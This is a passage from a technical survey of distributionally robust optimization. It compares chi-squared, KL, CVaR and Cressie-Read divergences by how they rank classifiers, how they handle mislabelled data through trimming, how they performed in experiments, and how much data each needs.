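When the data arrive as a stream, the count is of order 1/ε³ for a ≤ ½, compared with Jin and colleagues' 1/ε⁴. The improvement comes from a stronger assumption, that the gradients of individual examples change smoothly on average. The algorithm occasionally uses a large batch to estimate the gradient. Between large batches, it computes the gradients of a small batch at the current and previous points and adds the difference to its running estimate. This difference has little noise when the two points are close.

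Differentiability at zero weight also matters here, because Khan and Xu require the gradient with respect to the weights to be Lipschitz over the whole set of allowed weights. For a penalty with one weight per example, φ″ must therefore stay finite down to t = 0. Chi-squared and the higher Cressie-Read orders meet this condition. The KL penalty is strongly convex on the simplex, but it fails the condition because its φ″ is 1/t.

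In this application, the work also grows faster with the size n of the data set than the factor √n suggests. Each sampled term contains n qᵢℓᵢ, so the smoothness constants omitted from the rate increase with n.

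## Does the choice of divergence change the trained model?

Two divergences can weight the same examples quite differently and still produce the same classifier. In one case, every divergence produces the same classifier as ordinary training.

### When the loss only counts errors

The zero-one loss is 1 if the model misclassifies an example and 0 otherwise, so its average is the error rate p. Hu, Niu and colleagues proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) that the robust loss over a divergence ball ranks classifiers in the same order as the error rate, as long as the robust loss stays below its maximum of 1.

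The proof begins by averaging. Take any weights in the ball and replace each ratio with the average ratio of its group, where one group contains the errors and the other the correct predictions. The total weight q on the errors does not change and, by Jensen's inequality, the divergence does not rise. The robust loss is therefore the largest q for which

p φ(q/p) + (1 − p) φ((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ ρ,

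and the classifier affects this condition only through p. If p rises towards q while q stays fixed, both ratios move closer to 1 and the divergence falls. This leaves room to raise q, so the robust loss rises with the error rate.

For the chi-squared generator ½(t − 1)², the largest q is p + √(2ρp(1 − p)). At ρ = 0.1, a 5% error rate becomes a robust loss of 14.7%, and a 10% error rate becomes 23.4%.

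The ranking breaks down once the ball is large enough to put all the weight on errors. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, show that for order k > 1 this happens at an error rate of

(1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(−1/(k − 1)).

With ρ = 1, the limit on the error rate is 33% for chi-squared and 37% for KL. Every classifier with an error rate above the limit has a robust loss of 1, so the robust objective cannot rank these classifiers even when their error rates differ.

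The averaging step works for a penalty too, so the penalised robust loss also depends only on p. With a strictly convex generator, it has no such limit and rises with every additional error. To see this, suppose the loss on a correctly predicted example rises gradually from 0 to 1. The derivative of the robust loss with respect to that loss is the example's weight, which is never negative. At a loss of 1 the example ties for the largest loss, so its weight is at least 1/n, and the robust loss must therefore rise. CVaR, whose generator is flat, does have a limit because its value is the smaller of p/α and 1.

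Choosing hyperparameters by the robust zero-one loss on validation data therefore gives the same result as choosing them by the plain error rate, except for the ties above the limit.

**Reweighting groups can change which classifier is better.** The equivalence requires that each example can have its own worst-case weight. Suppose instead that examples in the same group share a weight, and that there are two groups, a majority of 90 examples and a subgroup of 10. Classifier C makes five errors, all in the subgroup. Classifier D makes nine errors in the majority and one in the subgroup, so its error rate is 10% in both. Reweighting individual examples always favours C, which has fewer errors. If the chi-squared penalty applies to group weights, D's robust loss is 0.10 for every λ, while C's is 0.05 + 0.0225/(2λ) for λ of at least 0.05. D therefore has the lower robust loss for any λ below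 0.225. Hu and colleagues recommend reweighting groups that the modeller expects to become more or less common.

### From counting errors to a smooth loss

Training normally uses a smooth loss, such as the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is positive for a correct prediction and grows with the model's confidence. For this case, which the zero-one result does not cover, Hu and colleagues show that any stationary point of robust training is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, one that responds more strongly to badly classified examples.

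For a penalty, the steeper loss is the term λφ∗((ℓᵢ − η)/λ) in the dual, with η fixed at its final value. KL with λ = 1 turns the logistic loss into

log(1 + (1/n) Σ e^(−mᵢ)),

so minimising it is the same as minimising the average exponential loss e^(−m).

Suppose that 90% of the examples with a particular input have a positive label, and that the model can fit any prediction for this input. The logistic loss gives a margin of log 9 ≈ 2.20 in favour of the positive label, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 0.90. The exponential loss gives half that margin, which lowers the predicted probability to 0.75 but leaves the predicted label positive.

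Hu and colleagues prove a general version of this agreement for divergence balls with a differentiable generator. If the classifier can be any function and the population is known, robust training with a standard classification loss gives the same decisions as minimising the error rate, at least on inputs with nonzero worst-case weight.

When a restricted model must trade one group's loss against another's, the choice of divergence can change the trained model. Suppose a model predicts a single number θ for everyone, under squared loss, and the correct value is 0 for 90 examples and 1 for the other 10. Setting the weighted gradient to zero shows that θ equals the total weight of the smaller group. Ordinary training gives θ = 0.10. With λ = 0.1, chi-squared gives 0.357 and KL gives 0.409. But chi-squared with λ ≈ 0.053 also gives 0.409, so tuning λ can remove the difference between the divergences,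 as varying the radius did in the earlier inventory problem. With many parameters and several groups, there may be no single value of λ that reproduces the other divergence's model.

An experiment that compares divergences should therefore tune the strength separately for each one.

### Networks that fit every example

A large network may reduce every training loss almost to zero. If the losses cannot be negative, a model with zero loss on every example minimises both the average loss and the robust loss, for any divergence and any λ or ρ. All such models have the same robust loss, even if their test errors on a small group differ greatly.

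Under a penalty, the weights also approach uniform as the losses shrink. If both of model A's losses fall by a factor of 100, the chi-squared penalty with λ = 1 reduces the subgroup's share of the weight from 27.1% to 10.2%, close to its share of the data. A chi-squared ball of radius 0.162 keeps the share at 27.1%, because scaling all the losses by the same factor does not change the ball's worst-case weights. The ball has no effect, however, once the losses are exactly zero.

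Reweighting earlier in training might still lead the network to a different zero-loss model, but it does not always do so. If a straight boundary separates two classes, gradient descent on either the logistic or the exponential loss moves a linear classifier towards the boundary with the widest margin. Switching from ordinary logistic training to KL with λ = 1 therefore does not change the eventual boundary.

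A better reply is that training need not reach this point. Regularisation and early stopping both leave some losses well above zero. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) trained ResNet18 networks to classify hair colour in photographs of celebrities. Zhai and colleagues saved a network after each of 30 passes through the data and used worst-group accuracy on validation data to select one from each run. The ordinary network had an average test accuracy of 95%, and the robust ones about 83%, so the selected models were clearly different.

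### Hard examples and wrong labels

An example can have a high loss because it belongs to a rare group or because its label is wrong. The weights depend only on the loss, so they can't separate these cases under any phi-divergence.

Zhai and colleagues tested robust training on COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, with 5,049 training examples. A small neural network trained with CVaR or a chi-squared ball was less accurate than one trained normally, both on average and in the worst of four demographic groups. Its test accuracy also fluctuated sharply during training, although the robust loss fell steadily. They then removed 1,000 examples in five rounds, each time training a model normally and dropping the 200 examples with the highest losses. Robust training became accurate and stable on the remaining data.

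This procedure probably removed some correct but difficult examples too, so the improvement does not prove that outliers caused the problem. In a second, more direct test, randomly flipping 20% of the labels in the cleaned data hardly affected ordinary training but made both robust methods much less accurate and less stable.

**The divergence affects how much weight examples with bad labels can gain.** In a chi-squared ball of radius ½, a fraction γ = 1% of the data can receive up to 11% of the weight. Under CVaR with α = ½, whose weights all lie in this ball, that 1% can receive at most 2%. For small γ, the maximum grows like √γ for the ball and like γ for CVaR. A chi-squared penalty with coefficient λ also gives linear growth if the losses span a range B, because no example's weight can then exceed 1 + B/λ times its original weight. With λ = B, 1% of the data can receive at most 2% of the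 weight.

DORO reduces this problem by trimming. At each step it sorts the losses in a batch, discards the fraction γ with the highest losses, and computes the robust loss on the rest. Zhai and colleagues prove that if the loss has a finite moment of order 2m, contamination raises the final robust loss above its minimum by at most a constant times

γ^(1 − 1/(2m)) for CVaR, and γ^(1/2 − 1/(2m)) for a chi-squared ball (with m > 1).

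No method can improve on either exponent. As m grows, the exponents approach those of the linear and square-root rates above. The theorem assumes that training finds the minimum of the trimmed objective, which is hard with a neural network.

The modeller must choose γ without knowing how many labels are wrong, and if γ is too high, trimming discards the examples that robust training should protect. With the chi-squared penalty and λ = 1, trimming the worst 5% of the toy data set leaves model B with a slightly lower robust loss than model A, 0.286 against 0.290. Trimming 10% removes the entire subgroup, and the losses become 0.10 for model A and 0.25 for model B. Training would then select model A, which neglects the subgroup.

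Trimming also makes the objective nonconvex. If two examples have losses θ² and (θ − 1)², discarding the larger leaves an objective with separate minima at 0 and 1. A smaller practical problem is that the algorithm rounds down the number of examples to discard, so at γ = 0.01 it discards nothing from a batch of fewer than 100.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) argues that DORO's algorithm has no convergence guarantee and can fail even to estimate a mean from contaminated data. It also argues that DORO's assumptions about the moments of the loss can give slower rates than robust statistics achieves under comparable assumptions about the data. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) applies similar trimming to a smooth objective that is averse to uncertainty about the distribution, and analyses the procedure's convergence.

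### Experiments with more than one divergence

Zhai and colleagues compared CVaR with chi-squared balls on three data sets. These were COMPAS, the CelebA photographs (162,770 training images) and CivilComments-Wilds (269,038 training examples), on which they trained the language model BERT to detect toxic comments. They tuned α, which sets the strength of both methods, and the trimmed fraction separately for each method. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals.

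| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments-Wilds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8 ± 0.2 | 53.9 ± 2.0 | 64.6 ± 2.5 |
| CVaR | 68.2 ± 0.3 | 66.4 ± 2.3 | 63.9 ± 4.4 |
| Chi-squared ball | 67.3 ± 0.6 | 67.8 ± 3.2 | 65.6 ± 1.5 |
| CVaR with trimming | 69.1 ± 0.1 | 72.2 ± 3.1 | 68.0 ± 2.1 |
| Chi-squared ball with trimming | 69.2 ± 0.1 | 68.3 ± 1.8 | 67.2 ± 2.5 |

Neither divergence is consistently better. Without trimming, chi-squared gives higher accuracy on the two large data sets and CVaR does on COMPAS. With trimming, the order reverses on all three. Most of these differences are small compared with the uncertainty. On CelebA, by contrast, either form of reweighting raises worst-group accuracy by at least 12 points over ordinary training. Without trimming, it also lowers average accuracy by 11 to 12 points.

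Zhai and colleagues report that trimming improved both average and worst-group accuracy on every data set, but in their own results for CelebA with the chi-squared ball, trimming lowered average accuracy from 83.9% to 82.2%.

They also found that the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy during training on CelebA was 21.5 points for CVaR and 19.1 for chi-squared, compared with 8.6 for ordinary training. Trimming 1% of each batch reduced the CVaR figure to 16.8 and the chi-squared figure to 13.0. However, CVaR used α = 0.1 and chi-squared used α = 0.3, so this test does not show that chi-squared is inherently more stable.

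Zhai and colleagues say that chi-squared needed the larger α because it is less stable. Their formula for the radius, ½(1/α − 1)², may also be a reason. Putting all the weight on a group that makes up a fraction α of the data gives a chi-squared divergence of only ½(1/α − 1). At α = 0.1, a radius of 4.5 would therefore protect such a group, but the formula gives 40.5, so their chi-squared ball is much more conservative than CVaR at the same α.

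The best values of α were far above the share of CelebA's smallest group, about 0.8%. Setting α to that share guarantees that the robust loss is at least as large as every group's loss, but not that the resulting network performs well. The results also depend on group labels in the validation data. Zhai and colleagues tried to select models without these labels, for instance by the lowest CVaR, and found no satisfactory rule.

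Hu and colleagues had earlier compared ordinary training with a KL ball of radius 0.5 on eight classification data sets, using linear models and 50 random splits of each. The KL ball gave a higher error rate on all eight. When they reweighted the classes in the test data to make the error as high as possible, the KL ball did better than ordinary training on two data sets, the same on one, and worse on five. Reweighting whole classes during training did better than ordinary training on seven. On the letter data set, class reweighting reduced the worst-case error from 36.6% to 22.5% but raised the ordinary error from 14.3% to 19.3%. This test favours class reweighting, because training and evaluation used the same divergence and radius.

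Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern with Pearson's chi-squared divergence. They used the same radius, but their generator was (t − 1)², so the ball had half that radius on the common scale. This changed the ball's size as well as its shape, yet the results were similar, which suggests that whether the method reweighted examples or classes mattered more than which of these two divergences it used.

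These experiments do not compare KL and chi-squared with each tuned separately, and neither do the earlier language-model and brain-tumour experiments.

### How much data each order needs

For the zero-one loss, the divergence does not affect which classifier training should select, but it does affect how many examples are needed to guarantee a low robust loss. Aigner-Horev and colleagues determine this number for balls of order k > 1. They want the robust loss to be within ε of the best in a given class of classifiers, whatever the population. With k∗ = k/(k − 1), the number of examples is of order

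max(1/ε², ρ^(1/(k − 1))/ε^max(2, k∗)),

up to logarithmic factors. If some classifier in the class makes no errors at all, the number falls to order

max(1/ε, ρ^(1/(k − 1))/ε^(k∗)).

Both expressions also have a factor that grows with the VC dimension of the class and the required confidence. As ρ falls to zero, they reduce to the classical rates 1/ε² and 1/ε, whereas the bounds in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* grow without limit as the radius shrinks.

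The extra demand arises because a ball can magnify rare errors. When the error rate p is small, the robust loss is of order p^(1 − 1/k), so a low robust loss requires a much lower error rate. The table shows the highest error rate that keeps the robust loss at 1% when ρ = ½, and how the number of examples grows once the term containing ρ dominates.

| Order | Highest error rate | Examples needed if a perfect classifier exists | Examples needed in general |
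|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,700 | √ρ/ε^1.5 | √ρ/ε² |
| 2 (chi-squared) | 1 in 10,000 | ρ/ε² | ρ/ε² |
| 1.5 | 1 in 150,000 | ρ²/ε³ | ρ²/ε³ |
| 1 (KL) | About 1 in 10²⁴ | Exponential in ρ/ε | At least exponential in ρ/ε |

For divergences of order below 2, errors too rare to estimate accurately determine how much data is needed in general. Above order 2, classifiers with substantial error rates determine this, as in ordinary learning, and the exponent stays at 2.

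Aigner-Horev and colleagues leave open how many examples KL requires and suggest that the number may not be polynomial. Their argument implies that it is exponential when a perfect classifier exists. In that case, a KL robust loss of at most ε requires an error rate of order ε exp(−ρ/ε), and the classical number of examples is proportional to the inverse of the error rate. A method that works for every population must also work in this case, so the general requirement is at least exponential in 1/ε.

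Ordinary training achieves the rates for k > 1 up to logarithmic factors, so a modeller who cares only about the zero-one loss gains nothing statistically from minimising the robust objective.

Li studies the simpler task of estimating the robust loss of a single fixed model whose losses lie between −B and B. This takes on the order of (B/ε)^max(2, k∗) samples for balls of order k > 1, up to logarithmic factors, and on the order of B²/(αε²) samples for CVaR.

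For divergences of order below 1, and for the variation divergence, no number of samples is enough for every population. Suppose the loss is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A sample of size 1/(2p) misses the event at least half the time. But the penalty for these divergences grows only linearly for large ratios, so a distribution in the ball can give the event a fixed positive weight however small p is. Li notes that the difficulty disappears if the worst-case distribution can also put weight on outcomes with zero reference probability.

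Futami and Fujisawa bound the average gap between the robust loss on training data and on held-out data. For CVaR and for balls of order above 1, their bound multiplies a measure of how sensitive the objective is to changes in the data by a measure of how much the model's predictions reveal about which examples it was trained on. If the predictions reveal nothing, the average gap is zero. The choice of divergence changes the first factor directly, but can change the second only by changing the trained model.

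These sample-size results are for balls, and the corresponding results for a penalty with fixed λ are often much better. When errors are rare, a ball lowers its implied λ and so magnifies them more, which a penalty with fixed λ cannot do.

For the zero-one loss, the dual is a minimum over η of expressions that are linear in the error rate p, so the penalised robust loss is a concave function of p. Its slope is therefore steepest at p = 0, where almost every loss is zero and η = 0. If φ′(1) = 0, the slope there is

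λφ∗(1/λ).

If L is the largest factor by which a penalty can magnify a small error in estimating p, then the number of examples needed is at most of order L²/ε². This number depends on the class of classifiers in the same way as in ordinary learning.

| Penalty | Steepest slope | Value at λ = 1 | Value at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 1 + 1/(2λ) | 1.5 | 6 |
| KL | λ(exp(1/λ) − 1) | 1.72 | 2,200 |

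KL and chi-squared need similar amounts of data when λ = 1, but the bound for KL is more than 100,000 times larger when λ = 0.1. The KL bound still grows exponentially, but in 1/λ instead of ρ/ε, so requiring higher accuracy no longer causes exponential growth.

Penalties of order below 1 can also avoid the impossibility result for balls if λ is large enough. For the zero-one loss, the slope is finite whenever λ > 1 − k. Reversed KL with λ = 2 has a slope of 1.39, lower than KL's slope at λ = 1. At λ = ½, reversed KL's slope is infinite. Any positive error probability then makes the population's robust loss at least 0.15, but a training set with no errors has a robust loss of zero.
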